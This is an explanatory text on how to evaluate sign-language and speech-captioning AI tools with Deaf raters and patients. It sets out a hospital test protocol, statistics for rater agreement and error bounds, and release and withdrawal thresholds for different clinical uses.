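Deaf signers can judge qualities that text-based scores don't measure, such as whether a signing avatar's question looks like a question. The results depend on who the raters are and what they compare.

Raters of sign-to-text software should watch the original signing and read the English output, so they need to be fluent in both languages. If they see only a reference translation, they may penalise the software for a mistake in the reference. It is better to start testing signing avatars with a Deaf viewer who doesn't know the intended message. The viewer explains what the avatar signed, and someone else compares the explanation with the original. A viewer who has already read "Are you allergic to penicillin?" may see a question even if the avatar's eyebrows never move to mark one.

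*SignGPT* (2026) has a good basic design for rating signed output. Twelve Deaf ASL users rated signed answers to 1,000 questions, with three people rating each one. The answers appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know which system had produced them. This is far better than the two signers and 15 samples used for *SignFLIP*. But all 12 raters were between 20 and 30 years old and had used ASL for at least ten years, so they didn't represent older signers or recent learners. They were also told to ignore flaws in the computer graphics as far as possible. That is reasonable for comparing translation models, but a patient using the system can't ignore flaws such as a hand passing through a chin.

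Testers also need to know whether the raters agree. Simple percentages can mislead, because people who put nearly everything in one category will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two clinicians in Ellis and colleagues' study agreed on 79% of the utterances. Most errors were harmless, so the clinicians would have agreed on about 54% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore (0.79 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.54, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. The clinicians mostly disagreed about whether an error had no effect or a minimal one. With three or more raters, testers can use related measures.

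Disagreement between raters can reflect a real difference in how well a system works for them. If signers from one region understand an avatar and signers from another don't, averaging their scores hides that regional difference, which is the most useful result. Testers should discuss such cases with the raters and publish the separate scores.

### A protocol for a hospital caption tool

Suppose a hospital wants to caption doctors' speech for deaf outpatients. The test could have six parts.

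**Recruitment.** The hospital recruits patients with different levels of hearing, including people who mainly speak, people who mainly sign and people who find written English difficult. In the television study, 87% of participants rated their own English as high, and the medical caption pilot left out people who mainly sign. The hospital also needs doctors with a range of accents and speaking speeds, because the error rate in captions of doctors' speech depends mostly on the doctor and the room. The chance that a patient notices an error depends mostly on the patient. If the tool also captions patients, their voices affect the error rate too.

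With everyone's consent, the hospital tests the tool in real conditions by recording ordinary appointments, including those with masks, noisy ventilation and relatives who interrupt. The tool runs live so that testers can measure delay, and a human captioner or interpreter is present in case it fails. Afterwards, a transcriber produces a reference transcript from a clear recording, and a second person checks it. In the medical pilot, Hughes and colleagues used professional captioners' transcripts as their reference, so any mistakes by the captioners would have counted against the software.

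To measure serious errors, clinicians and deaf patients agree before the test on what counts as a critical statement. This might include medicine names, doses, dates, warnings and instructions containing "not". Two clinicians and two deaf readers then grade every mistake in those statements, including missing text and invented text that could pass for an instruction, without knowing whether software or a person made it. Testers report the word error rate (WER) separately.

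**Noticing.** Real appointments may contain too few serious caption errors to show how often patients catch them, and testers can't ethically add more. Testers can plant errors in mock appointments, if participants know beforehand that some captions will be wrong and learn afterwards which ones were. The warning will make participants more alert than usual, so they will probably catch more errors than patients would in real appointments. If 60 people each see five serious planted errors and together catch 180 of the 300 before their appointments end, then d, the chance of noticing a serious error, is 60%. Testers should also count how often people question a correct caption, because constant checking makes a tool tiring to use.

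Participants have some mock appointments with the tool and others with the help the hospital would otherwise provide, in random order. After each one, they explain in their preferred language what they have to do next. People who don't know which help each participant had then mark the answers. Mistakes made by the hospital's usual help count too. One participant in Hughes and colleagues' pilot said that court reporters who had captioned for her sometimes made mistakes, and that she found the software more accurate.

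The hospital publishes separate results for each group, with a margin of error for each. If a group is too small for a useful estimate, the report should list it as "not tested" instead of counting it as covered by the average. A single average would have hidden a difference in the television study, where hard-of-hearing viewers marked delayed broadcast captions down by two points, more than deaf viewers did.

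### How many trials are enough

A test without any serious errors doesn't show that the tool never makes them. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, this gives a 95% upper bound of p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the hospital can say that the rate is probably under 1%. It needs 3,000 clean trials to say that the rate is probably under 0.1%.

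Here a trial is one critical statement, and an appointment may contain many. If it contains 20 and the error rate is 1%, about 18% of appointments will include at least one serious error. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 2% will. Patients will catch some of these errors, but if they catch 60%, a 1% error rate still leaves about 8% of appointments with at least one serious error that nobody catches.

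The trials must also be independent, but statements by the same doctor are not. Suppose ten doctors provide 30 statements each, and results for the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1, which is 3.9. The 300 statements are then equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3.9%. Recording more doctors therefore adds more information than recording the same ones for longer.

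Requiring zero errors can also reject a good tool by chance. A tool with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would still make at least one serious error in 300 trials about a quarter of the time. The hospital can reduce this risk with a larger test that allows one serious error in about 475 trials, or two in about 630, since either result also supports a rate under 1%. It has to choose the size of the test in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding trials until the tool passed.

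### Release, withdrawal and monitoring

The hospital could set a different limit for each use. The figures here are suggestions, and patients should help set the real ones.

| Use | Highest acceptable rate of serious errors | Clean trials needed | Condition of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions and booking | 5% | 60 | Staff show the room or time in writing |
| Describing symptoms at a routine visit | 1% | 300 | The doctor writes down any medicine or date |
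| Medicines, test results and consent | 0.1% | 3,000 | A human captioner or interpreter is available |

The tool should also do at least as well on the test of understanding as the available alternative. If it passes for booking but not for consent, the hospital releases it for booking only.

Testing has to continue after release, because a supplier can change the software at any time. The hospital can keep a private set of recordings and test every new version on them before patients use it. It also needs to check captions from real appointments, because complaints reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. Staff should compare the captions with recordings from a random sample of patients who have agreed to this, then delete the recordings.

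The same kind of arithmetic can help decide when to withdraw a tool. Suppose a use has a limit of 0.1% for serious errors, and staff check 2,000 critical statements a month. A tool at that limit would average two serious errors a month and make six or more in fewer than one month in 50, so six would be a sensible point at which to suspend that use. Any error that injures a patient should lead to an immediate review, whatever the monthly total.

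### What strict limits cost patients

One objection to this protocol is that it could keep a useful tool from people who have nothing better. Suppose deaf patients who lip-read and exchange notes misunderstand 10% of critical statements, and captions would reduce that to 2%. A hospital that allowed captions only if patients misunderstood no more than 0.1% would leave them worse off. The cost of testing is also a problem, because a small Deaf-led developer may not be able to pay people to check 3,000 statements, as a large company can. Gathering enough recordings of people with unusual voices would take even longer.

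Setting different limits for different uses partly addresses this. A small developer could manage sixty error-free trials, and patients could have captions at the reception desk while testing continued for medical conversations. Patients who joined the trials would get captions straight away, with a person there as backup. Hospitals could share one set of recordings so that developers didn't each have to collect their own.

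Limiting a tool to approved uses works less well when a conversation changes subject. A patient booking an appointment may mention chest pain, and a busy receptionist may not recognise that the tool's approval no longer covers the conversation. Such limits also don't settle what to do in an emergency, when the patient needs captions of the kind of information that has the strictest limit.

In an emergency with no interpreter, it is fairest to compare captions with what the patient would otherwise have, and captions with a 2% error rate may easily be the better choice. The hospital should tell the patient about the risk and write down the essentials. For planned appointments, captions should be compared with the interpreter or captioner the hospital is supposed to provide. Otherwise a hospital could make almost any tool pass by offering patients nothing else.
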